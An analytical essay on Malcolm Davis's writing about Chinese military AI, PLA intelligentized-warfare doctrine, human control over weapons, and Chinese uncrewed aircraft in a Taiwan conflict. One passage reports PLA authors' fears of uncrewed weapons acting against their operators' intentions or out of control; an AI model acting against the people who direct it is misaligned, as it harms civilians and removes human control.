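# Malcolm Davis on Chinese military AI and deterrence in the Indo-Pacific

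## Who Malcolm Davis is and what intelligentized warfare means

Malcolm Davis is a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank in Canberra. He writes about air power, space, uncrewed weapons and the growth of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese Communist Party's military. PLA thinkers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be used throughout weapons, command and decision-making in future wars, and they call this intelligentized warfare. Broadly, Davis argues that AI could let the PLA decide and shoot faster than its opponents, and that large numbers of uncrewed aircraft could keep American and allied forces too far away to help Taiwan. He therefore thinks Australia should build up its own uncrewed forces, cheaply and in large numbers.

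Davis makes his argument across several pieces from 2020 to 2025. Only one, a column of about a thousand words that he wrote with a co-author, explicitly discusses Chinese military AI at any length, so much of what follows draws on other people's work.

### Career and institution

Davis took a doctorate in strategic studies at the University of Hull, on maritime and naval capability in Asia, according to ASPI's biography. An older biography, Policy Forum's *Malcolm Davis*, gives the subject as the Revolution in Military Affairs in Asia, which is compatible with ASPI's description. Strategists used "Revolution in Military Affairs" to mean the idea that sensors, networks and precision weapons would change war so much that forces organised in the old way would lose. Chinese writers now make a similar claim about AI.

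From 2000 to 2007 Davis lectured for King's College London at the Joint Services Command and Staff College in Shrivenham, which trains British officers. Davis then worked for the Australian Department of Defence until March 2012, in Navy Headquarters and in Strategic Policy Division. ISDP's *Malcolm Davis*, a short profile from a European policy institute, describes the navy job as work on strategy and force structure, meaning what a military should own and how much of it. Most of Davis's recent work still addresses that question. Davis next held a research fellowship on Chinese military modernisation at Bond University, and joined ASPI in January 2016.

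ASPI was founded in 2001 and calls itself an independent, non-partisan think tank in the front matter of Davis's *Aligning for advantage* (2025). Parliament of Australia's *Overview of annual reports examined* records that it is also a Commonwealth company, controlled by the federal government, within the Defence portfolio. In the 2023–24 financial year, the Department of Defence provided A$4 million in core funding, or 32.8 per cent of ASPI's revenue (ASPI 2025). Other federal agencies gave 28.8 per cent, bringing the Australian government's share to about three-fifths. Overseas government agencies gave 14.1 per cent and the private sector 6.4 per cent. ASPI has told the Senate that Defence is its largest funder, and it maintains that its range of funding sources and its peer review system protect its research from undue influence.

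The funding is relevant when Davis recommends defence spending, but he doesn't simply repeat the Department's views. Much of *Aligning for advantage* criticises the Department for buying too few uncrewed systems, and too slowly.

### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists divide modern war into mechanized, informatized and intelligentized stages. Iida traces this scheme through Chinese military books and newspapers in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, which Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies published in English in January 2022. One source, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, treats materials, energy and information as the essentials of war. Mechanized forces rely on materials and energy, using tanks, ships and aircraft to destroy people and equipment. Informatized forces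 rely on information. They link their units so that the services can fight together, and they try to paralyse the enemy's chain of command, for instance by cyberattack. In an intelligentized force, machines would also help make judgments and decisions.

An air-defence battery under missile attack illustrates the difference between mechanized, informatized and intelligentized warfare. In a mechanized force, the outcome depends on the range of the battery's guns and how much ammunition it has. An informatized battery also receives tracks from distant radars and aircraft, and an officer looks at the combined picture and gives the order to fire. In an intelligentized battery, software sorts the tracks, picks the targets and may also give the order, because the officer is too slow.

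Iida reports that Yuan Yun and two co-authors from China's Academy of Military Science proposed that last step in the *PLA Daily* in April 2019, arguing that intelligentized systems should receive command authority in air, missile and network defence.

The PLA drew the earlier stages from wars that other countries had fought. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an undated essay for the American defence think tank CSBA, Ben Noon and Chris Bassler connect mechanization with the Second World War and informatization with American operations in the 1991 Gulf War, but they name no war for the AI stage. The literature on that stage is largely prediction, some of it wild, such as one Chinese author's suggestion that Star Wars will "become a reality".

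The idea entered official language quickly. China's 2015 defence white paper described war as evolving towards informatization. The 2019 white paper repeated the point and added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". In 2020, the PLA's National Defense University published a new *Science of Military Strategy*. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads that book as a decisive turn that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. This may be a little strong, since a university's strategy text is much better evidence of what senior officers discuss than of what their units can do. Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, also expects no decisive Chinese edge in the short term, because of limited access to advanced chips, organisational habits and unsolved technical problems.

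### A term without a fixed definition

Chinese authors disagree on what "intelligentized warfare" covers. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University define it as war that relies mainly on AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai, at the same university, ties it to networked devices and extends it across land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum, cyberspace and the "cognitive" domain, meaning the minds of leaders and commanders. Noon and Bassler found that, when they wrote, the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan.

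Chinese writers disagree about how much AI will change warfare. Li Shijiang's group expects a break comparable to the arrival of gunpowder or the steam engine. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, sees AI as a continuation and further development of networks the PLA already has. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, takes a position between them, arguing that intelligentized war must be a higher form of informatized war because AI is a kind of information technology, but that AI might still transform fighting as nuclear weapons did, depending on how the technology develops. Iida thinks most participants in the PLA debate could accept something like this. Anyone planning against the PLA should expect a faster version of the current force if Wang is right, but the current force is a poor guide if Li Shijiang's group is right.

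*China military watch* (Lyons Jones and Davis 2020) summarises a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, of how the PLA produces doctrine. Party theory is at the top. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, turns it into strategic principles, and the Commission and the Academy of Military Sciences then write operational concepts. The PLA's official media contribute ideas at a lower level. Several of the definitions and proposals above come from that level, so they are better read as contributions to a debate than as orders.

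### Who decides, a person or a machine

Military writers describe human control over a weapon in terms of a loop. A person *in the loop* must approve each action. A person *on the loop* supervises and can intervene, but the machine does not wait for approval. When people are *off the loop*, nobody takes part in real time.

PLA thinkers also disagree about how much control people should keep. Yuan and co-authors would give machines most authority in fast tactical fighting, but want people in direct command where an action is politically sensitive or the situation is complex. Machines could do part of the campaign planning, such as selecting targets and allocating resources, while people would decide when to start and stop fighting and would control weapons that can kill on a large scale. Li Minghai goes much further and imagines neural networks that eventually make strategic decisions with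 no human involvement.

Davis says Australian policy is to always keep humans "on the loop". He accepts the legal and ethical obligations behind this policy, but thinks that the focus on them and a cautious approach to technology slow the Australian Defence Force (ADF) in acquiring autonomous systems on a large scale.

The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* uses "uncrewed" for vehicles that people pilot remotely and fully control, and "autonomous" for intelligent machines. Davis often uses the words interchangeably, sometimes for the same aircraft. Yet a photograph of an aircraft with no cockpit shows only that nobody is on board, not how much the aircraft can decide for itself, which depends on its software.

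### Networks, distance and denial

Three more terms are central to the argument. The first, C4ISR, stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. It refers to the networks a force uses to see, decide and direct fire. These include, for example, the satellite that spots a ship, the link that carries the image, the headquarters that identifies the ship and the channel that passes its position to a missile battery. Together they let a force run its decision cycle, the repeated sequence of detecting, judging, deciding and acting. Each side tries to complete the cycle faster than the other, which is why AI looks attractive to the PLA and why enemy networks look like good targets.

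Anti-access and area denial (A2/AD) is the use of missiles, aircraft, submarines and sensors to keep an enemy out of a region, or to make the region too dangerous to operate in. Western analysts usually apply the term to China, and Davis does so when he writes of Chinese aircraft driving the United States and its allies away from the maritime approaches to East Asia. But he also recommends A2/AD for Australia, which would use a similar method to guard its own northern approaches as China would use to keep allied forces away from Taiwan.

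Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, whereas deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterwards. Australia calls its version of deterrence by denial a strategy of denial. The government adopted it in the 2024 National Defence Strategy, which requires the ADF to be able to deter or defeat an adversary that tries to project power through Australia's northern approaches. The government published a successor on 16 April 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Preparing for Australia’s strategic challenges* (2026), and the Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) finds that it largely continues this approach.

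Davis has objected that the ADF is too small to carry out the strategy. It has excellent ships and aircraft, but very few of them. In Davis's terms, it lacks mass, meaning enough weapons and platforms to keep fighting after losing some.

### The writings, 2019 to 2026

Davis was discussing AI weapons in public by March 2019, in an interview for the Cyber Security Weekly Podcast's *Pre-War Phase, Warfare & Cyber* (2019). The show notes list drone swarms (groups of uncrewed systems that coordinate their actions) and hypersonic weapons among the topics, but include little of Davis's reasoning. Their opening quotation, about seven domains of war, is from an American general, Mike Dana.

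The column with Charlie Lyons Jones appeared on 6 November 2020 in *The Strategist*, ASPI's commentary site. It discusses doctrine, specifically how the PLA hopes to use AI to speed up command and attack enemy networks. Lyons Jones and Davis drew on the RAND study, *PLA Daily* articles and the work of Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology. They signed the column jointly, so no particular sentence can be credited to Davis alone.

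By 2025 Davis's subject had shifted to hardware. On 25 September he published *China may soon reach far into the Pacific with many uncrewed bombers* (2025) in The Strategist, prompted by satellite pictures of a large new aircraft at an air base in Xinjiang. The article also draws on a military parade in Beijing earlier that month. It does not use the terms "AI" or "intelligentised" (Davis's spelling). *How Australia could build a northern wall of drones* (2025), published in The Strategist on 7 November, proposes that Australia respond with layers of uncrewed systems across its northern approaches. Two days later Davis told a New Zealand broadcaster, in RNZ's *Could NZ plug into Australian 'drone wall' to keep China at bay?* (2025), that "the whole point of this is to generate mass".

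*The Strategist*'s web pages often omit the author's name, but both articles are clearly by Davis. He lists them as his own in the notes to *Aligning for advantage*, and Open Forum's *No crew, big problem* reprints the September article with his byline.

*Aligning for advantage*, the December 2025 report, is Davis's fullest statement of what the ADF should buy and how. It presents China as the reason for urgency, citing the Beijing parade and apparent uncrewed bombers as signs of a "race", but it does not analyze how the PLA would use AI. Most of the AI it discusses is Australian. In an imagined conflict in 2035, a "silicon commander" at an Australian headquarters tests decisions against live intelligence and advises the humans in charge. In 2020, Lyons Jones and Davis had described China as having much the same ambition.

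Davis's 2020 column relies on what Chinese officers write about machine decision-making, while his 2025 articles rely partly on pictures of aircraft. Neither can establish that the aircraft carry the software the officers describe. Procurement records address that question more directly. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, released a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA had published in 2023 and 2024, a month before CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) appeared in *Foreign Affairs*. Davis has done no comparable work in the pieces discussed here.

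Davis's comment on the new defence strategy, in The Strategist's *NDS 2026* (2026), also focuses on Australia. He welcomes more money for the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that works alongside crewed fighters, and the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine. He also approves of higher spending on counter-drone defences and asks when the government will buy ground-based missile interceptors. He cites cheap Shahed-type drones, used in the fighting in Iran and Ukraine, as a threat, and does not mention China.

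## Faster command and attacks on enemy networks

Lyons Jones and Davis begin their 2020 account of Chinese tactics with an article by Tang Jiaming in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Tang treats combat as a race through the four steps of the decision cycle, in which the slower side has no time to react. The steps are nearly the same as those in American air force colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the version Western officers know. Tang also wants the PLA to study how enemy commanders think so that it can confuse them at the moment of attack, and to surprise them with weapons they have never seen.

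Tang's article is about informatized war, the stage before AI. Lyons Jones and Davis add the AI themselves, and they expect the PLA to use it in two ways. Within its own forces, AI would help to plan operations, manage networks and advise commanders. Against an enemy, it would help the PLA to attack C4ISR and the "sensor to shooter" links, which carry a target's position from the sensor that detects it to the weapon that will fire at it. If the PLA decided quickly and had already wrecked its opponent's networks, it could make rapid use of the long-range missiles at the centre of its area denial. The opponent would be slow to see the attack coming and to organise a reply.

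Davis's claim about attacking networks is well supported elsewhere. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, note that the Pentagon regards "system destruction warfare" as probably the PLA's main theory of how to fight. It aims to paralyse an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts. A related PLA concept, multi-domain precision warfare, relies on AI to find the enemy's weak points.

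### One ship, four steps

Suppose a Chinese radar satellite passes over the Philippine Sea and records forty ships, one of them an American destroyer moving at 30 knots. Staff officers take half an hour to find the destroyer in the image, identify it, get approval to fire and send its position to a missile battery. By then it could be anywhere within 28 kilometres of that position, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. If software cuts the half-hour to three minutes, the area shrinks to 24 square kilometres, a hundredth of the size, because it grows with the square of the delay.

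However, AI does not shorten the missile's flight. If the flight takes ten minutes, the total delay falls from 40 minutes to 13, and the circle becomes only nine or ten times smaller.

Most of the time saved is in detection and judgement, where software can pick out ships, compare them with radio signals and civilian position broadcasts, and rank the likely warships. It can also propose which battery should fire. PLA purchasing follows roughly this pattern. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for finding, locating and tracking targets, and several were for software that combines data from different sensors to follow ships at sea.

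Judgement may be the hardest step to automate. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found Chinese experts who worried about sea conditions that confuse sensors and about telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. Stationary targets on land are easier. In early 2026, the Chinese start-up MizarVision used automated detection on commercial satellite images to identify American F-22 fighters and allied air defences, according to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The process took hours, fast enough for a parked aircraft but would be far too slow for the destroyer.

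A single broken link can stop the sequence. If the Americans jam the satellite's downlink, no image arrives. If they cut the channel between headquarters and the battery, the software may have the right answer within seconds, but nobody can act on it. The destroyer's own weapons depend on a similar chain, and the PLA is seeking ways to break it. Probasco and colleagues found requests for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and for a library of jamming algorithms.

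### Does speed push people out?

Lyons Jones and Davis expect faster warfare to leave less time for human control, so that armed forces rely on machines to control advanced weapons and even to decide how to use them. The Pakistani general Nauman Zakria raised a similar concern in May 2026 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore. He said that AI compresses the decision cycle until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough", according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

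This is much truer of some kinds of fighting than of others. If an officer took a minute to approve the shot at the destroyer, the ship would move another 900 metres or so, which matters little when the flight takes ten minutes. In missile defence, a minute may be all the time available. In a campaign with hundreds of targets a day, officers can't give every target enough attention, even when no single decision is urgent.

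Some PLA authors expect AI to take over military decision-making. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the about 370 military theory articles that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed military AI. Decision-making was the most popular of four main uses, with 40 articles, ahead of uncrewed weapons (27), operations to influence how people think (14) and battlefield awareness (10). Some authors expected AI to take over in phases. At first a commander would ask a language model about similar past wars. Later the model would draft reconnaissance and firing plans, and eventually AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat.

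The official line in *PLA Daily* is more conservative. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number stating that the human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the ratio rose from about one for every 21 AI articles to one for every 16. Lim counted keywords and did not interpret each article closely. He treats the result as evidence of the military's public commitments, which may differ from officers' private beliefs.

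The disagreement persisted in late 2026. Syzov (2026) reported in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian news article, that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, had written that algorithms should produce optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. In November, Zhang and Meng (2026) proposed in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a *PLA Daily* essay on how intelligentized war changes cognition, that machines calculate while people continue to make strategic judgements and weigh values. They also advised commanders to stop looking for the optimal plan, because it keeps changing in a fast fight. Instead, they wrote, software should list the options with their estimated odds and downsides, and the commander should choose the most adaptable one.

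### Chinese and Western restraint

Lyons Jones and Davis write that Western governments argue among themselves about whether AI and lethal autonomous weapons are compatible with the law of armed conflict. The two writers say it is "not clear" that China thinks about future war in this way. They base this doubt partly on a *PLA Daily* article that predicted changes in warfare too large to estimate.

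China had taken a public position two years before the column. On 13 April 2018, its delegation to a United Nations expert group said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would still let countries develop and build them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the American think tank CNAS. CNAS concluded that the diplomatic promise was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons. China has also called for international rules on military AI, including binding ones eventually, but its position paper does not mention restricting lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Next Web. No major military power has accepted binding limits on them.

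PLA authors share many of their Western counterparts' worries. Takagi found warnings about uncrewed weapons acting against their operators' intentions, unintended first strikes, and fighting that moves faster than political leaders can follow. Some authors wanted a human in the loop because they feared that an out-of-control system might kill civilians indiscriminately. Bresnick found similar fears in Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, including that AI nobody can explain would be dangerous in nuclear command or early warning.

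The column is therefore too skeptical if it means that Chinese officers do not think about law and ethics. But their writing is weak evidence of how the PLA would behave. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether these concerns have ever delayed or cancelled a Chinese weapon, and a ban only on a weapon's use is very hard to verify before a war starts.

### From articles to working systems

Takagi concludes that the PLA knows AI might disappoint but is pursuing it anyway because it hopes to design a new kind of war that the United States is unprepared for. He compares this with two cases from the 1920s. Air power theorists wrongly predicted that bombing alone would break an enemy's will. German officers developed their ideas about armoured warfare when tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 they beat a French army that had more and better tanks. We can't tell from a newspaper survey which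 of these cases the PLA will resemble.

The Chinese specialists whom Bresnick studied were pessimistic about putting military AI into practice. Bresnick read 130 journal articles and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles, 20 of them by people affiliated with the PLA. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the armed forces kept some of their data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in over four decades, so its training data came from exercises that were smaller and less intense than combat. Jamming could cut drones off from their ground stations, and drone video was more than the data links could carry. Several authors doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon in enough situations to trust it.

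These articles are now four to six years old, and some of their complaints are outdated, such as the claim that AI cannot handle abstract concepts. Better models do much less to overcome jammed radio links or missing combat records. Bresnick also warns that many of the authors worked outside the PLA, and that those who knew about secret successes would be unlikely to publish them.

CSET's procurement study is more recent and closer to practice. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, and closely read a large subset. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting and expected some to fail. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. In some, the PLA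 asked for advanced American chips or for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The dataset excludes classified documents, and it does not show whether the PLA got anything that worked.

Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence of working systems. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that an earlier CSET study of 2,857 award notices from the same two years found 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which won more than once. This shows that the PLA is buying from a wide range of suppliers, though a brigade may never use the software a company delivers.

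Writing for a general audience in *China's AI Arsenal*, CSET researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul make the bolder claim that the PLA "is delivering" on its AI ambitions. Their examples don't show this, because they are mostly of things the PLA is developing or has asked for, such as drone swarms that coordinate attacks and software for robotic dogs. A month earlier, they had written that they could not tell how far the PLA was adopting these technologies successfully. They are more convincing on the pace of the PLA's experiments, from which they expect it to learn quickly even if many fail. They also concede that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, such as the electromagnetic signatures of various radars and weapons.

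### Officers whom the Party does not trust

The 2020 column hardly discusses the people who would use these systems. ASPI's publications from 2025 do, though Davis is not credited with them. Callick (2025), in *The People's Liberation Army*, argues that Xi Jinping has given the PLA cutting-edge weapons but doubts the loyalty, competence and honesty of its senior officers, including some he appointed himself. The Strategist's *As China's military shows off a mighty arsenal, its people are untested* (2025) cites a collision between Chinese navy and coast guard ships off the Philippines that August. The collision was only one accident, but it was a failure of the kind of coordination that intelligentized warfare requires.

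In January 2026 the purges reached Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, when China's defence ministry announced investigations of both. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 have now gone. Lim thinks Xi's purges and his enthusiasm for AI both arise because he does not trust his commanders and hopes machines can compensate for them.

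It's unclear whether this distrust would make the PLA faster. The CSET researchers think the PLA may be tempted to use AI in place of a weak officer corps, and worry that it would then misread military and diplomatic signals. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick raises the opposite possibility, that centralised decision-making could keep the PLA from making good use of AI advice. In the destroyer example, software might identify the ship in a minute, but the battery commander might then lose most of the time saved by waiting twenty minutes for permission from a headquarters that doesn't trust him. To avoid this delay, the Party would have to let either junior officers or machines decide, and its record with officers suggests it would be uncomfortable with both.

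### American use of AI in 2026

The United States has done in combat much of what Lyons Jones and Davis expected China to do. On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. They used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, on classified networks during the operation, according to press reports cited by The Cove. Its exact role is secret. The Cove's essay infers that Claude helped cut the time information took to get from sensor to commander from hours to minutes, and sometimes to under 90 seconds, but the 90-second figure is an analysts' projection that the Pentagon has not validated.

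The air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February, involved AI on a much larger scale. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has confirmed its forces used "advanced AI tools" to sift data and speed up targeting decisions. According to The Cove, AI recommended over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and there were about 900 strikes in the first 12, leaving people at most 48 seconds to review each target. That figure is twelve hours divided by 900, which assumes that one person checked the targets one after another and that nobody had approved any of them before the war. Neither assumption is likely, but 900 strikes in half a day still leaves little time for careful review.

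American space and cyber forces acted first to disrupt and blind Iran's air defences, and the mass of strikes followed. This sequence is very close to the one Lyons Jones and Davis attributed to the PLA.

The description of the West as cautious also looks out of date. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, although Claude stayed in use during the opening strikes on Iran. American policy still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over AI systems, but the government was willing to punish a supplier for insisting on its own limits.

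The United States led in the military use of AI in 2026, and China was trying to catch up. Syzov reports that Xi called in July for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. The CSET researchers credit the American armed forces with advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but expect rapid Chinese experiments to keep the gap narrow. The campaign against Iran is also a poor guide to a war with China, because Iran could not attack American satellites and networks the way the PLA plans to. It showed how fast the United States can strike when its own links are working.

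### Denying the PLA this way of fighting

Lyons Jones and Davis conclude that the way to beat the PLA may be to deny it the ability to wage intelligentized war "from the outset". They end the column by saying that the challenge is to do so effectively.

They do not say what to attack. In the destroyer example, the Americans could jam the satellite, cut the channel to the battery, put out decoys or feed false data to the image-sorting software. Decoys look attractive because some of the experts in Bresnick's study thought Chinese sensors were vulnerable to false targets and camouflage, and using decoys does not require an attack on Chinese territory. Probasco and colleagues also recommend deception, measures against Chinese sensors and more resilient American systems. They would also keep export controls on advanced chips, a form of denial that starts in peacetime.

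Destroying a headquarters might achieve less than the column implies. Zhang and Meng want soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres each to observe and judge independently, so that the decision cycle continues after a command post is hit. But their scheme still relies on them sharing information, and Bresnick's experts thought swarms needed more complex communications than ordinary remotely controlled drones. An enemy would therefore have to disrupt many small links at once instead of a few large ones, and keep doing so as the network rearranged itself.

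The most dangerous omission is when the attacks would start. "From the outset" could mean in the first hours of a war or before the first shot. Early attacks on Chinese command networks would come when leaders in Beijing knew least about what was happening, and some of Bresnick's experts already feared that cyberattacks on nuclear command systems could set off a crisis. Lyons Jones and Davis do not discuss how to separate conventional targets from nuclear ones, or which of these tasks would fall to Australia.

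## Uncrewed aircraft and the defence of Taiwan

Davis's September 2025 article in The Strategist draws on satellite pictures of a large flying wing, a tailless aircraft shaped like the American B-2 bomber, at Malan air base in Xinjiang. The American news site The War Zone (TWZ) called the aircraft the GJ-X. Davis uses the pictures to support an argument about who could reach Taiwan in a war.

China is developing several uncrewed aircraft. Besides the GJ-X, Davis points to the CH-7, which could be a surveillance aircraft, and to two fighter-sized drones shown in the Beijing parade of 3 September. Uncrewed aircraft normally cost less to run than crewed ones, so China could buy a great many. Armed with long-range missiles, perhaps hypersonic ones, they would threaten more allied bases and ships. American and allied forces might then be unable to get close enough to interfere with a Chinese crossing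 of the Taiwan Strait. Davis does not spell out the effect on deterrence, but it follows that the prospect of help for Taiwan would deter Beijing less if Beijing expected that help to come late or not at all.

### Guessing a mission from a photograph

Davis infers long range, endurance and stealth from the GJ-X's size and shape, and suggests that it might even carry nuclear weapons. TWZ's *China’s Huge ‘GJ-X’ Stealth Drone Appears To Have Been Spotted* later reported an apparent sighting of the aircraft in flight in October 2025 and put its wingspan at about 42 metres. Its mission is still uncertain, but TWZ's *China’s Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base* (2026) describes the design as suited to surveillance and also capable of heavy strikes at very long range. China has not officially acknowledged the aircraft.

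Davis wrongly gives the CH-7 "similar dimensions" to the GJ-X. Chinese state media put the CH-7's span at 27.3 metres, according to Trevithick (2026) in *China’s Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow*. The CH-7 was also not new in 2025, since its maker had shown a full-scale mock-up in 2018. Davis may have confused it with the WZ-X, which fits his description better. The WZ-X is an even larger drone, spanning about 52 metres, that satellites photographed at Malan in May 2025. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *China’s Huge WZ-X Stealth Drone’s Strange Wing Configuration Confirmed*, think it looks best suited to long surveillance flights, though they do not rule out strikes.

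The CH-7 first flew in December 2025, three months after the article. Wen Xi, an engineer who worked on it, says it can fly for 16 hours, find valuable targets covertly and pass their positions to long-range weapons. Zhao (2026) reports in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* that it would carry munitions only "eventually".

The parade drones might have been models. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, the two large ones were detailed enough to be either real prototypes or elaborate mock-ups, while the smaller ones were less convincing. Satellite pictures have since strengthened Davis's case, because they now regularly show a drone very similar to one of the large types at Malan.

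One of the other parade drones appeared at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, next to a stealthy aircraft that nobody had seen before. The Chinese military commentator Fu Qianshao examined the new aircraft on state television and found no weapons bay or optical sensors. Fu thought it might be a reconnaissance aircraft or possibly a gunnery target, according to Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*. Analysts working from satellite images of Malan have much less evidence than Fu had.

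### Who flies them

Photographs show even less about autonomy. The best evidence comes from the GJ-11, a smaller stealth attack drone that the PLA Air Force showed in 2019 and declared in service in November 2025. A year later, state television broadcast close-up footage of the drone and described its first live-fire strike. Newdick (2026) adds in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* that Beijing is advertising the drone's teamwork with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters.

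Human operators control the GJ-11 throughout its flight from a cabin that a transport aircraft can carry to the front, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). The GJ-11 may also have more independent modes that state television chose not to show. But if operators control the GJ-X in the same way, it will need a data link across thousands of kilometres of ocean, which allied forces would try to jam.

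### The price of stealth

Davis gives no price for any of these aircraft. His claim that China could afford "great mass" relies on the general rule that uncrewed systems are cheaper, which is plausible for running costs. Global Times reports that two of the GJ-11's operators converted to the aircraft in five months, and crews can do much of their training in the cabin. Removing the pilot lowers the purchase price of a 42-metre stealth aircraft far less, because the aircraft still needs engines, radar-absorbing materials and satellite communications.

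China makes cheaper drones with long range. The propeller-driven CH-9 weighs up to five tonnes at take-off, carries 490 kilograms of weapons and can stay airborne for 40 hours. The American MQ-9 is broadly similar. The United States had lost 45 of them in the war with Iran by August 2026, about a quarter of its pre-war fleet, according to a Washington Post report cited by Asia Times (2026). Some crashed after losing contact with their operators. Drones like these would probably not last long near Japanese or American air defences.

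China might therefore have to choose between many drones that are easy to shoot down and fewer that are harder to shoot down. Davis warns that high costs would defeat the purpose of building allied combat drones, but he doesn't apply this warning to China.

### Bases stay where they are

A Chinese uncrewed bomber would need more autonomy to attack a moving target than a fixed one. Asia Times argues that China's interest in such aircraft could stem from America's dependence on fixed bases in the Pacific. A runway on Guam does not move, so planners can load its coordinates before take-off and the aircraft can attack even if it loses contact. A destroyer will have moved by the time the aircraft arrives, so a person or software has to find it again. American forces hunting mobile missile launchers in China would have a similar problem.

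Davis's concern about bases is therefore much better founded than the concern about ships, and it hardly depends on AI or the GJ-X. The PLA already has about a thousand medium-range ballistic missiles, probably for targets beyond Taiwan, according to *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. It also has the DF-26, which can reach moving ships beyond the Second Island Chain, the line of islands that includes Guam. Allied forces would have trouble getting close to Taiwan even if the GJ-X turned out to be a surveillance aircraft. A bomber would mainly help China sustain its attacks, because it could return with cheaper bombs after China had used up its best missiles, and could attack the many small airfields to which American aircraft would disperse.

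Surveillance drones may threaten ships more than any bomber does. Asia Times cites Jonathan Caverley's argument that large uncrewed aircraft could locate American carriers for Chinese missiles if the PLA lost its satellites. Jamming the satellites would then no longer be enough to protect the ships. Even an unarmed CH-7 could pose much of the threat Davis describes, provided that it could survive and send back its data.

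### The Pearl Harbor warning

Davis also fears that large uncrewed bombers would help China to open a war with a surprise attack on American and allied forces, like Pearl Harbor. The article cites a US National Defense University study, Wuthnow (2025) in *Taming the Hegemon*, of what PLA analysts write about keeping the United States out of a war over Taiwan. China could attack the intervening forces directly, deter American leaders from intervening, take Taiwan before help arrived, or persuade America's allies to deny American forces the use of their bases. PLA writers concentrate on the first two because they consider them the most decisive. The targets they discuss include air and naval bases, fuel depots, aircraft carriers and early-warning aircraft.

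The study is good evidence that the PLA is thinking about heavy strikes on American bases. It is weaker evidence for a surprise attack, which Davis compares to Pearl Harbor, because in his own summary China tries deterrence first and strikes if that fails. Wuthnow (2025), in *How China Could Counter U.S. Intervention in War Over Taiwan*, observes that some wargames assume the PLA will strike first, but that Beijing has other choices.

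Bombers are also an odd choice for the opening minutes of an attack. Guam is about 3,000 kilometres from the Asian mainland. At 800 kilometres an hour, a typical speed for a subsonic jet, the flight would take nearly four hours, and a single detection on the way could alert the defenders. A ballistic missile covers the distance in well under half an hour. Uncrewed bombers look more useful in the following days, once the defenders have lost radars and interceptors.

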